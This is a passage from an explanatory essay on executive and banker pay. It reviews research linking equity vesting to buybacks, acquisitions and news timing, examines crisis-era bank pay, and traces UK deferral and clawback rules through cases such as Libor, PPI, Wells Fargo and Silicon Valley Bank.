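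The evidence on later harm is thinner. According to the draft, companies that accelerated vesting trailed the stock market by about 14%, adjusted for risk, over the two years after 2005. Because the comparison is with the whole market, whatever led these companies to accelerate vesting could also explain their poor returns.

The rule also affected whether executives stayed. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that voluntary departures of chief executives rose from 5% to 21% after these companies removed vesting periods, since leaving no longer meant giving up so many options. According to Ladika and Sautner, the typical departing executive was in their mid-fifties, and many went on to company boards or jobs in private equity. An executive who is planning to leave has less reason to start long projects, whatever the share price does. Some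 of the fall in investment may therefore have come more from planned departures than from any wish to sell at a high price, though it would still be an effect of the shorter window.

The result also may not apply to every company, because it comes from companies that were willing to drop vesting periods to avoid an accounting charge. More cautious boards might have seen a smaller response, or stopped it.

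### Buybacks, acquisitions and the years afterwards

Neither study of investment can trace the harm very far, because nobody sees what a cancelled project would have earned. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) therefore examines two decisions whose results are easier to trace: *buybacks*, in which a company buys its own shares, and acquisitions of other companies. Both can raise the share price quickly.

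Buybacks are convenient to study because researchers can judge the purchase by the later share price, even if the buyback did not affect that price. If a company pays $100 for a share that would have dropped to $80 anyway, the remaining shareholders have overpaid by $20. Those who sold at $100, who may include the chief executive, have gained.

The sample ran from 2006 to 2015 and contained more than 93,000 company-quarters for each type of decision. A company was 1.2 percentage points more likely to buy back shares in a quarter when one standard deviation more equity was vesting, compared with a usual rate of 37.5%. It was also 0.6 points more likely to announce an acquisition, compared with a usual 15.8%. The increase in buybacks was about the same after controlling for investment, so companies weren't simply spending money they had saved by cutting research.

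Returns on the company's shares, compared with the market, then followed this pattern:

| Period | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Two quarters around the event, as a yearly rate | +0.61 | +1.47 |
| First year after | −1.11 | −0.79 |
| Second year after | −0.75 | −0.37 (not statistically significant) |
| Third year after | not statistically significant | −0.73 |
| Fourth year after | not statistically significant | −0.62 |

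Each figure is the percentage-point difference associated with one standard deviation more vesting equity. A minus sign means returns were lower than after other buybacks or acquisitions, not necessarily that shareholders lost money. In the published version, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) report lower returns for two to three years after buybacks and four years after acquisitions.

This is the closest any of the vesting studies comes to showing costs that arrive after the executive has been paid. Some of the later shortfall must be the earlier rise reversing, but not all of it, because the gain around an acquisition is about 0.7% over half a year, while the shortfalls over the next four years add up to about 2.5%.

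Write-downs show the delay even more directly. A buyer usually pays more for a company than its identifiable assets are worth, and records the excess as *goodwill*. If the buyer later concludes that the company is worth less, it has to write the goodwill down. For deals made between 2006 and 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with extra write-downs of 0.28% of the deal's value within two years, 0.78% within three and 0.93% within four. A board that looked back after two years would have seen less than a third of the four-year total.

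Edmans and colleagues use the software company Bazaarvoice as an example. It bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012, and its shares rose above $20. Officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust case, which forced Bazaarvoice to give up PowerReviews, and the shares fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the deal would remove their main competitor, and Edmans and colleagues infer that these executives probably expected a lawsuit. The case shows that insiders can sell after a deal but before its harm lowers the share price, though it is little evidence of whether vesting prompted the deal.

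Two findings count against the explanation that chief executives bought back shares because they looked cheap. According to a summary of the study by one author's university (HKUST, 2023), returns had been unusually high in the month before buybacks that coincided with more vesting. And in the two days after a buyback announcement, chief executives sold on average 0.011% of their company's shares, compared with 0.005% in the two days before. Someone who thinks the shares are cheap doesn't normally sell their own. Part of the increase may come from company rules, though, since many companies let insiders trade only in certain periods, often just after earnings come out.

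The acquisitions also fit the motive. According to HKUST, more vesting equity was linked to more deals paid for in cash, but not to those paid for wholly or partly in shares. Investors tend to react better to cash deals because they don't dilute existing shareholders.

The pattern could also arise because the measure of vesting equity rises with the share price. A company whose shares have just soared will have more valuable equity vesting, and its shares may then do badly for reasons unrelated to the executive's pay. Edmans and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared each company with others like it, and again when they valued the options in a way that depended less on the current price. These results make this explanation less likely but don't quite rule it out.

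The result also requires investors to miss information they could find. Companies disclose vesting schedules, so investors could give less weight to a buyback announced just before a large batch of shares vests. The authors reply that the schedules are scattered across filings and footnotes and take a lot of work to piece together. That seems plausible for most shareholders, but perhaps less so for a large fund that could profit from doing the work.

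### News in the vesting month

Executives can also raise the share price without changing the business, by choosing when to announce news. The study that used Eyler's shares as an example covered 337,547 news items and separated those whose timing the chief executive could probably control, such as product launches and conferences, from those with a fixed date, such as annual meetings.

Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues estimate that companies released 20% more of the news whose timing they could choose in months when vesting made a share sale more likely. The increase was in positive news. Companies released less news in the months just before and after, which suggests that executives were rescheduling announcements rather than inventing them. News with a fixed date did not shift. The share price rose by about 0.4% over the 16 days after an announcement in a vesting month, but by only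 0.25% over 31 days. When an announcement came within 30 days of a vesting date, the chief executive's next share sale typically came five days after the announcement.

The 20% is the estimated difference between a month with a planned sale and a month without one. A vesting date raises the chance of a sale by only 11 percentage points, so the vesting month itself adds about 11% of 0.57 news items, or one extra item in every 16 vesting months. Norli (2014) made a similar calculation from the figures in an early draft with the same title and got one in 35. He thought only about half of those items would be delayed news, which worried him more than news released early.

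Norli also wondered why investors wouldn't learn to expect good news just before executives sell, and why executives didn't also delay bad news until after the sale. The later version still finds no change in negative news, possibly because holding back bad news while selling shares carries a much greater legal risk than bringing forward a product launch.

Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues claim only a small cost to shareholders. The average chief executive has $5.26 million of equity vesting a year, so a 0.4% rise in the share price is worth about $21,000 to them, which is tiny next to the value of the company. The people who lose are mainly those who traded, or made other decisions, while the news was being held back. The study is still unusually clean evidence of timing, because moving an announcement by a few weeks takes little effort and doesn't affect the company's products or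 costs, which leaves few reasons to do it other than its effect on the audience.

### How large the effects are

All these effects are small, and the structure of executive pay helps to explain why. In the study of investment, the average chief executive held about $5.7 million of equity that had not yet vested. If an executive with that holding and another $2.1 million vesting this quarter took an action that raised the share price by 1% now but left it 1% below its original level later, they would gain $21,000 on the vesting equity and lose $57,000 on the rest. Such an action is profitable only when a large part of the holding vests at once, or when the executive expects to leave before the price falls.

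The direct cost of the buybacks is modest as well. The average company in the sample was worth about $5 billion, and companies that bought back shares spent about 0.95% of their value on them in a quarter, or $47.5 million for a company of average size. If those shares lagged the market by the 1.9% that the first two years' figures imply, the remaining shareholders would be about $900,000 worse off. Acquisitions could cost far more because a bad deal can damage the whole company, but it is harder to say how much of a four-year shortfall one deal caused.

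These figures are averages, so they would not reveal whether a few executives do a great deal of damage while many do none. The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Edmans is an author of three of them, and all three rest on the same idea and largely the same source of pay data. A separate 2018 study by Moore, cited by Edmans, Fang and Huang, confirmed the link between vesting and buybacks but did not follow the returns. Ladika and Sautner's study of an accounting change is the most valuable check because it reaches a similar result about investment using a different method.

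The studies make it likely that some executives act with their own vesting dates in mind. If they do, plain delay isn't the full explanation, but the studies don't quite show that executives deliberately time the harm. An executive who announces an acquisition before selling may want the higher price and give no thought to when the costs will appear, or may sincerely believe in the deal. Even then, the slowness of the harm matters, because the price would not have risen if investors had seen the cost at once. In none of the studies did executives have to choose between a fast harm and a slow one, as the banker did in the earlier example.

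A longer vesting period doesn't remove the problem either, because, as Edmans, Fang and Huang point out, the shares must vest eventually and the temptation returns when they do. They suggest that boards look harder at decisions made when a lot of equity is about to vest, and spread a large grant over several dates in the year. They also suggest letting some shares vest only after the executive has left, much as Rajan proposed for fund managers.

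### Behaviour when a clawback period ends

These studies all examine vesting dates. None tests what people do as a clawback period runs out, and the results don't automatically apply to that case because the two dates create different temptations.

An executive whose shares are about to vest wants a high price soon, and so has a reason to please investors now. A banker whose bonus will soon be beyond the reach of clawback has already had the money for years, and the share price that month won't change the amount. The banker wants any misconduct to stay hidden until the clawback period ends. Evidence of concealment would therefore be problems that come to light just after the period ends rather than just before, and less willingness to report them as the date approaches. To show that someone had chosen a slow harm, researchers would have to examine the original decision and ask whether the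 person could have made the same profit through either a faster or a slower harm.

Such a test would be difficult. Under the British rule described earlier, a bonus awarded in January 2015 would normally have been safe from clawback after January 2022. But a banker who stayed would still have had six later awards at risk, so the incentive would have weakened only slightly then. It would have changed much more for someone who left the bank in 2015 and had no later awards to lose. Research on how companies change their accounting after adopting clawback doesn't help here, because it covers the start of the clawback power rather than its expiry. A proper test would need the date of each decision, the date its harm came to light and the date each award became safe. Banks and their supervisors are much better placed than outside researchers to combine these dates.

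## Bank losses and misconduct that surfaced after the bonuses were paid

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the best-known example of pay awarded for profits that later disappeared. Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, had to sell itself to JPMorgan in March 2008, and its rival Lehman Brothers went bankrupt six months later. The chief executives of both banks lost hundreds of millions of dollars on shares they still held. Economists disagree about whether those losses show that the banks' pay schemes were not to blame.

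### Cash taken out of Bear Stearns and Lehman

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (*The Wages of Failure*, 2010) used official filings to calculate what the top five executives at each bank received between 2000 and 2008. The figures below are in millions of January 2009 dollars and exclude salaries, which were small by comparison.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
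| Share sales, minus the cost of purchases and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

A shareholder who held either bank's shares throughout lost most of the investment, while both teams of executives made large net gains. Those gains were probably larger than estimated, because Bebchuk and colleagues counted undisclosed pay as zero and valued some of the Lehman executives' initial holdings at later, higher prices.

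Bear Stearns and Lehman paid bonuses for results that did not last. To justify bonuses for 2006, Bear Stearns' pay committee cited record earnings and a 37% rise in the share price. Bear Stearns paid its top executives no bonuses for 2007, but Lehman paid about $16 million, citing another record year and its strong risk controls. Neither bank's pay arrangements required executives to return earlier bonuses, and the executives kept all of them.

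Both banks did restrict share sales. Executives generally had to wait five years before selling shares they had received as pay, although they could often exercise Lehman's options within about a year because a rising share price brought the date forward. Five years is longer than the three-year deferral in the UK example earlier, but it did little to restrain people who had been at the bank for a long time. Each year, another five-year-old award became free to sell. Between 2000 and 2007, the Bear Stearns executives sold 8.1 million shares, compared with the 6.8 million they held in 2008. At Lehman they sold 23.5 million and still held 18.8 million. (These counts leave out one executive at each bank.)

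### The losses of bank chief executives

One argument in the bank executives' defence is that they kept many of their shares, and someone who expected a collapse would surely have sold more. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, held shares worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007 and got $61 million for them after the collapse. Richard Fuld of Lehman lost $931 million from the peak value of his shares.

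Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, looked for the same pattern across 95 American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Over the next two years, chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares. The median loss was $5.1 million, because a few people with enormous holdings raised the average. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reported case of a chief executive using derivatives to hedge against a fall.

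They also tested whether banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives had more at stake. They measured this stake as the dollars an executive would gain if the share price rose 1%. When it was one standard deviation higher, the bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower, and its return on equity was 10.5 points lower. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary did no worse than others, after adjusting for differences such as size.

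Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives took risks they thought would benefit shareholders, and that the risks turned out badly. The link between larger stakes and worse share returns depends on how the stake is measured, and it was not statistically significant when they used the percentage of the bank that the executive owned. Their finding that large shareholdings did not protect banks is more secure.

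One possible reason, based on the model by Hoffmann and colleagues, is that shareholders of a heavily indebted bank may themselves want more risk, so a chief executive who serves them faithfully can still run a dangerous bank. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú found in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis* that among highly indebted American financial firms, those whose chief executives had more wealth tied to the share price were more likely to fail.

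### What the losses show about motive

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they cover different years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz show that most chief executives did not see the crash coming in 2007 and 2008. But banks had made many of the decisions that led to it years earlier, including the move into packaged mortgages. Bebchuk and colleagues show how much the executives of two banks took out in the meantime.

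*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2011) describes a hypothetical trading strategy that each year has a five in six chance of earning $500 million and a one in six chance of losing $5 billion. On average it loses about $417 million a year. Investors wrongly believe that the worst loss is $1 billion, which would make the strategy profitable on average, so the share price rises. There is a 48% chance that four years will pass without the big loss, and an executive who sells some shares every year can make a fortune by then. Because nobody knows which year the loss will come, the executive would still own plenty of shares when it did.

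Executives who lost heavily at the end may therefore still have knowingly taken a bad risk, and those who sold many shares earlier may have been honestly optimistic, since executives often sell to spread their wealth. Bebchuk and colleagues accept this. They conclude that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, but not that the incentive changed their decisions.

Bhagat and Bolton studied the chief executives of 14 of the biggest American financial firms to test whether bad incentives or honest error led to the firms' losses. They argue that under bad incentives, executives would have gained while shareholders lost, whereas under honest error both would have lost. The executives received $2,662 million from cash pay and net share sales between 2000 and 2008 and lost $2,013 million on their shares in 2008, so they came out $649 million ahead. But an honest executive who sold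 shares regularly during the boom would also have come out ahead. The result also depends on the starting year, since the group lost $412 million overall when counting from 2004.

Bhagat and Bolton's figures show Fuld $311 million worse off, while those of Bebchuk and colleagues imply that he gained about $222 million. Bhagat and Bolton subtract everything his shares lost in 2008, including paper gains from the boom. Bebchuk and colleagues subtract only what he owned in 2000, which is a better way to tell whether he ended the period richer. Neither figure shows whether he would have earned more by running a safer bank, which matters most for his incentives. Bebchuk and colleagues note that the executives would have made much more if their firms had survived.

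Bhagat and Bolton's comparison with smaller banks is more informative. At the 14 large firms, the median chief executive's net sales over the period came to 59.7% of initial holdings, compared with 4.0% at banks that took no government rescue money. The large firms' chief executives sold more relative to their initial holdings, but they may also have received more shares to sell, which would raise the percentage even if they were just as willing to keep their shares.

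Executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman probably did not plan for the collapse to come after they had cashed out, since they would not then have kept so much stock. They may still have gambled knowingly. *Paid to Fail*, a newspaper version of a study by Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, cites a court-appointed examiner's finding that Lehman's executives deliberately chose an aggressive strategy with more risk and more debt. That finding shows that they chose the risk, but not that they chose when the harm would appear. The same outcome could also have occurred if the banks promoted people whose risky trades had made money so far, but the pay figures can't test this because they cover only people who had already reached the top.

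### When executives were free to sell

A large shareholding gives an executive little reason to think about the distant future if the shares can be sold tomorrow. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's main measures combine shares and options that executives could sell soon with those they had to keep for years. Kolasinski and Yang (2018), in *Managerial myopia and the mortgage meltdown*, instead measured how much of their holdings chief executives could sell or exercise under their contracts, and how soon.

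How long chief executives had to wait before selling their holdings did matter. Firms whose chief executives could sell more of their holdings sooner had greater exposure to *subprime* mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), were more likely to get into financial difficulty, and paid more in fines and settlements for subprime-related fraud. Their shares also did worse in the crisis after adjusting for risk.

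Both findings can be true, because a chief executive may have a large stake and still be free to sell it quickly. Kolasinski and Yang's result is more relevant to deferral, since it concerns when pay becomes safe. It also fits the studies of vesting and investment described earlier. However, it is more exposed to the identification problem, because managers at risky firms may insist on being able to sell early. The fraud settlements are harder to explain this way, because an honest but risky firm has no obvious reason to commit more fraud. Even so, a firm that sold more subprime loans would have been more exposed to lawsuits over them.

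### Why riskier firms might pay more

*Yesterday's Heroes* (Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, 2015) argues that a risky firm has to pay its managers more even if they have no influence over the risk. The argument is about reverse causation, and it concerns the amount of pay rather than its timing. Bear Stearns, Lehman, the mortgage lender Countrywide and the insurer AIG all paid their top executives unusually well for their size and type of business, and all failed or nearly failed. On this argument, the high pay need not have encouraged the risk.

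The argument rests on a standard model in which a manager owns a fraction β of the firm's output. The manager dislikes uncertainty to a degree γ, and the output varies by chance with variance σ². To hire the manager, the firm must offer total pay of

outside offer + personal cost of effort + (γ/2) × β² × σ²

The last term compensates the manager for uncertainty. For the same stake, if it is $1 million at a steady firm, it is $4 million at a firm whose results are twice as volatile.

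A risky firm could save money by giving the manager a smaller stake, but then the manager would have less reason to work hard. In the simplest version of the model, the best stake is the same at both firms if the value of the manager's extra effort rises in proportion to volatility. A skilled trader at an aggressive investment bank may well affect profits more than a manager at a quiet insurer does.

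Cheng and colleagues checked this against pay at 349 American financial firms from 1992 to 2008. They adjusted pay for each firm's size and type, and measured risk by how strongly the firm's shares had moved with the stock market in the previous year. Pay was 0.27 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of extra risk, while executives' ownership stakes hardly varied with risk. The relationship between pay and risk was almost as strong, at 0.23, when they used the firm's risk in the year it went public, often long before the pay in question. Riskier firms also earned more from their assets, and large institutional investors owned more of their shares. Such investors are usually better placed than small shareholders to resist excessive pay, so their presence suggests that at least some shareholders wanted the risk.

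These results make it hard to blame high pay alone for the crisis. Pay may still have had an effect, because a firm's early contracts could have encouraged a lasting habit of taking risks. The results also don't explain why some executives could sell their shares sooner than others. If the argument is right, though, deferral targets the wrong people, as Hoffmann and colleagues feared.

### Five cases and their dates

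Official investigations give better information about when harm began and when people found out. The table lists these dates for four scandals and one bank failure, and the pay that the banks could still withhold or recover.

| Case | Main period of conduct | Came to light | Pay still at risk | Pay recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment protection insurance | About 1990 to 2010 | Formal complaint in 2005; banks' court defeat in 2011 | No required deferral before 2010; deferred bonuses afterwards | Nearly £2 million at Lloyds in 2012 |
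| Libor | 2005 to 2009 at Barclays | Press reports in 2008; official findings in 2012 | As above | Up to £20 million given up by Barclays' former chief executive |
| Foreign exchange | 2008 to 2013 | Press reports in 2013; official findings in 2014 | Deferred bonuses for later years | Unvested awards withheld at RBS |
| Wells Fargo | 2002 to 2016 | Press reports in 2013; official findings in 2016 | Executives' unvested shares and some paid awards | More than $180 million, including cuts to current pay |
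| Silicon Valley Bank | Mainly 2020 to 2022 | March 2023 | Unvested shares | None before the bank failed |

Bonuses were a large part of pay in British finance when the first two scandals were growing. According to Angeli and Gitay, bonuses reached 34% of total pay in finance and insurance in 2006, compared with less than 5% in the rest of the economy. Banks could pay the whole bonus in cash at the end of the year. UK rules on bankers' pay took effect only in January 2010, after most of the damage in both scandals had been done.

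### Payment protection insurance

Lenders sold payment protection insurance alongside loans, to cover the repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many customers did not need it, could not have claimed on it or did not know they had bought it. The charity Citizens Advice formally complained to the competition authorities in September 2005, and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, began fining lenders the following year. In April 2011 the industry lost a court case over compensation. The scandal cost Lloyds, one of the largest sellers, £3.2 billion that year, according to Insurance Times' *Bank to claw back up to £2m in bonus pay-outs*.

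In February 2012 Lloyds cut the bonuses it had awarded 13 executives for 2010. The Independent's *Lloyds cuts bonuses for all staff after PPI scandal* put the total at nearly £2 million and described the cuts as the first use of the rules that followed the crisis. Lloyds recovered about £1 for every £1,600 that the scandal cost it in 2011. The newspaper reported that Eric Daniels, the former chief executive, lost £580,000 of a £1.45 million award. Four other current and former directors lost up to £262,500 each, and eight less senior executives lost 5% of their awards.

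The court defeat came soon enough for Lloyds to cut 2010 bonuses, but most of the policies had contributed to bonuses for earlier years, which Lloyds had long since paid and could no longer recover.

Selection is the best explanation of this case. Deliberate timing needs a date to aim for, and there was no compulsory deferral period before 2010. But competition between lenders did reward the sales. The Competition Commission found that lenders used profits from the insurance to offer cheaper loans. A lender that sold only suitable policies would have had to charge more for its loans and would have lost borrowers to the others. This could happen even if managers believed in the product. London South East reported that in February 2013 Daniels was still saying most of the policies had not been mis-sold, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

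Lloyds then mishandled many of the complaints, but this time the bank found out while it could still withhold the relevant pay. In 2012 and 2013 it told complaint handlers to assume that its original sales process had been sound, which led them to reject some valid complaints. By February 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the successors to the Financial Services Authority, was investigating, and Lloyds had frozen deferred shares from its senior executives' 2012 and 2013 bonuses. The FCA fined the bank that June, as its *Lloyds Banking Group fined £117m for failing to handle PPI complaints fairly* records. This harm surfaced much sooner than the original mis-selling because customers knew at once that the bank had rejected their complaints and could appeal to an ombudsman.

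### Libor

Banks helped set Libor each day by reporting the interest rate at which they thought they could borrow. The Financial Services Authority found that, from January 2005, traders at Barclays had asked colleagues to report rates that would benefit the traders' own positions. During the financial crisis, Barclays also reported rates that were too low because it feared that higher ones would make it look weak. *The Wall Street Journal* questioned the accuracy of Libor in April 2008, but British and American authorities did not fine Barclays until June 2012. The fines came to about £290 million.

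Barclays' chief executive, Bob Diamond, resigned within days and gave up deferred bonuses worth up to £20 million. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which the authorities fined in February 2013, said it would recover about £300 million by cutting that year's bonuses and reducing earlier awards. Much of that money came from people who had nothing to do with Libor, so the recovery protected shareholders more than it punished the traders.

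The harm surfaced late mostly because it took time to detect. A false rate immediately changed what banks and their customers owed one another, but the people who lost money couldn't see that anything was wrong. The traders relied on others not noticing, but they had no reason to prefer damage that would appear in five years over damage that would appear in two. The low rates during the crisis had even less to do with bonus dates, since the bank was trying to protect its reputation at the time.

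### Foreign exchange

Traders at several large banks shared information about their clients' currency orders in private chatrooms, then tried to move the rates at which those orders would go through. Bloomberg reported on the practice in June 2013. In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion for failing to control it between January 2008 and October 2013, and American regulators imposed further fines the same day. The FCA also fined Barclays £284 million in 2015.

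Banks could withhold more of the pay this time, because the UK had required deferral since 2010 and the misconduct continued until 2013. RBS stopped unvested bonuses from vesting for staff whose conduct it was reviewing. But banks could not take back most bonuses from 2008 and 2009, and the clawback rule took effect too late to cover any bonus paid during the misconduct.

The dates offer little evidence that the traders deliberately timed their misconduct. The FCA treated the whole period as one continuous failure, although compulsory deferral began two years into it. The failure also continued for more than a year after the Barclays fine had shown traders that they could lose their jobs and bonuses over old chat messages. Traders who were watching that risk closely would probably have become more careful. Most probably they thought nobody would ever find out, in which case it made little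 difference how long their pay stayed at risk. This is most likely a case of plain delay, although nobody has checked whether individual traders changed their behaviour when deferral began.

### Wells Fargo

To meet sales targets, branch staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The US Department of Justice later traced the misconduct back to 2002. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal regulators, who said that staff might have opened about two million accounts without permission. The bank paid another $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations.

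Wells Fargo recovered large sums from two senior executives. The chief executive, John Stumpf, gave up $41 million in unvested shares in 2016. In April 2017 the board took back about $28 million more, which he had received in 2016 from a 2013 award. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, lost about $67 million in unvested shares and options. The board could do this because both had received large awards in recent years and the misconduct was still going on when the bank settled. It could not have recovered Stumpf's pay from the early 2000s in the same way.

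Selection explains the improper sales at the branches well. An inquiry for the board found that managers had pushed sales targets they knew to be unrealistic, and that the bank kept dismissing individual staff instead of changing the targets. Over five years it dismissed about 5,300 people for improper sales, while managers with the highest sales figures won promotion. The inquiry also found that staff who broke the rules blamed pressure from managers more often than the bonuses. Deliberate timing is an unlikely explanation for this kind of harm, because a customer might notice an unwanted account on the next statement.

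Wells Fargo also complicates the link between high pay and scandal. Cheng and colleagues list it among the financial firms whose top executives received low or moderate pay for the firm's size and type.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, grew quickly in 2020 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

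The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank had linked senior executives' pay to short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. It also found that in 2022 the bank had removed protection against rising interest rates, which helped current profits. Both findings suggest that pay may have influenced the bank's decisions. But the harm surfaced within about two years of the main bond purchases, which is within an ordinary deferral period. The bank could have deferred its cash bonuses for three years and cancelled them when the losses appeared.

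There is little sign that anyone timed the losses deliberately. The chief executive, Greg Becker, sold about $3.6 million of shares on 27 February 2023, less than two weeks before the collapse, under a trading plan he had set up in January. The sale raises the question of what he knew when he set up the plan, but it isn't evidence of why the bank bought the bonds in 2021. The bonds would have lost value whenever interest rates rose, and nobody at the bank controlled when that happened. Ordinary delay best explains why the losses surfaced late, though executives whose pay depended on several years of results might have bought fewer of the bonds.

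The executives' remaining shares became almost worthless when the bank failed, but the failure did not by itself require them to repay the cash bonuses they had already received. In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors for mismanagement. It had to prove its case in court, which a bank applying malus does not have to do.

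## How long regulators made the windows, and what falls outside them

Before the financial crisis, British banks decided how long to defer bonuses. Executive directors at the biggest banks waited one to three years, according to Angeli and Gitay. Regulators later required at least three years, then seven for the most senior staff, and in October 2025 they cut the seven-year minimum to four. Clawback, which they added in 2015, lasts longer than deferral but covers fewer kinds of loss.

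### How senior managers came to wait seven years

The rules in force from 2011 made banks with more than £15 billion of assets defer at least 40% of a bonus, or 60% of a large one, for a minimum of three to five years, and most banks chose three. The rules applied to *material risk-takers*, the employees whose decisions can affect a bank's risk.

Two British bodies soon questioned this length. In November 2012 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, noted that executives' long-term share awards ran for three to five years. The average business cycle lasted five and a half years, and a credit cycle, the slower rise and fall of borrowing, lasted eight to 30 years. In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, an inquiry that followed the Libor scandal, suggested letting regulators make banks defer a substantial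 part of someone's pay for up to ten years.

The length of a cycle is only a rough guide to how long losses take to appear, because a careless loan made just before a downturn soon shows its losses, while one made just after may take almost a whole cycle. Suppose banks made bad loans at a steady rate, and a downturn every five and a half years exposed all of them. A three-year window would catch 55% of the bad loans, a four-year window 73% and a seven-year window all of them. If the loans were exposed only when an eight-year credit cycle turned, a seven-year window would catch 88%. With a 30-year cycle, even the commission's ten years would catch only a third.

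The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority explained their reasoning in a consultation paper, *Strengthening the alignment of risk and reward* (2014). They estimated that the average business cycle lasted 5 to 7 years, though some British cycles since the war had lasted 9 to 11. They put credit cycles at 8 to 20 years, and some misconduct cases pointed to delays of 10 to 20 years. A period of 8 to 11 years would have covered the longest business cycles and the shortest credit cycles, but the regulators proposed 7 years for senior managers, mainly because people care less about money they will receive far in the future.

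One study they cited suggested that financial executives discount future pay at about 30% a year. At that rate, £100,000 due in four years is worth £35,000 today, and £100,000 due in ten years is worth £7,000. In the earlier example of a banker with £300,000 at stake and a harm that takes eight years on average to surface, the threat of losing the money would be strongest with a window of about three years, when it would be worth £43,000 in today's money. A seven-year window would reduce that to £28,000. But 30% is a very high rate. At the 10% used earlier, the threat is strongest at about six and a half years, close to what the regulators chose.

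The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening the alignment of risk and reward* (2015) set out the final rules, which applied to work done from January 2016. Senior managers, such as chief executives and heads of main business areas, had to wait seven years for their deferred bonuses to vest in full, with nothing vesting before the third. Risk managers had to wait five. The regulators had proposed five years for everyone else too, but kept the existing minimum of three to five. That last group included traders and the people who approve new products, so someone who approved a product that failed slowly might have a whole bonus safe from malus after three years.

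### Where the clawback period starts

Clawback began as a separate proposal, with a window of a different length. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Clawback*, a consultation paper from March 2014, proposed that banks be able to reclaim each part of a bonus for six years after it vested. The regulator based the six years on the time limit for suing over a contract, not on how long banking losses take to surface, because a bank that reclaims a bonus relies on the employment contract.

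Some respondents objected that the clawback period would be added to the deferral period, so a bank that deferred pay for longer would also extend the time until clawback ended. This might discourage banks from lengthening deferral. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepted the point, and its final policy, published in July under the same title, *Clawback* (2014), set a single clawback period of seven years from the date of the award, however long the deferral.

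For the earlier £500,000 bonus, the two versions would have ended clawback at these times:

- On the £200,000 paid at once, the proposal would have ended it after Year 6 and the final rule after Year 7.
- On the £100,000 paid in Year 1, both would have ended it after Year 7.
- On the payments in Years 2 and 3, the proposal would have ended it after Years 8 and 9, and the final rule after Year 7.

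The change made much more difference to senior managers once their deferral reached seven years. The proposal would have left their last payment open to clawback until Year 13. Under the final rule, the seven-year clawback period ended just as that payment vested, so the bank could normally never claw it back. But the bank could cancel the payment at any time before it vested, which is far easier than recovering money already paid.

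A bank can extend clawback to ten years for senior managers, but only if an investigation is under way and the bank tells the manager within seven years of the award. The extension helps when an inquiry is slow, but not when nobody suspects anything until Year 8, because the deadline for extending has passed by then.

If a seven-year rule had existed earlier, it would still have covered bonuses from the whole period of Barclays' Libor misconduct when the bank was fined in 2012. But by the time the banks lost their court case over payment protection insurance in April 2011, the rule would no longer have covered bonuses awarded for those sales before April 2004.

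### Losses that are nobody's fault

The March proposal would also have let banks reclaim bonuses for any reason that justified malus, including a severe downturn in the performance of the bank or the employee's business unit. Many respondents doubted that banks could enforce this, because they expected clawback to require stronger proof than malus. The regulator dropped downturns as a ground for clawback and kept misbehaviour, serious error and failures of risk management.

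That decision matters most for slow harm. A downturn is the only one of the original grounds that a bank can establish from its accounts alone. Without it, the bank has to show that someone did something wrong, which gets harder as the years pass.

The remaining grounds still go beyond deliberate wrongdoing. An honest mistake can count as a serious error, and in *Remuneration* (2025), its guidance to banks, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects them to consider managers who should have known about a failure or whose seniority made them accountable for it. A bank could also treat an oversized bet as a failure of risk management. It can't reclaim pay for a decision that seemed reasonable, stayed within the bank's limits and passed its usual checks. Such decisions can lose money through bad luck or through hidden tail risk, which can look just as reasonable if the bank's risk managers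 misunderstood it too.

Recessions cause many losses that nobody is to blame for, because loans that seemed sound go bad when borrowers lose their jobs. The regulators had justified a long deferral period by the length of the business cycle, but clawback did not cover losses from a downturn unless somebody was to blame for them. Between 2016 and 2025, deferral partly made up for this for senior managers, because firms could still apply malus in response to a downturn for seven years after the award.

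### The cut to four years

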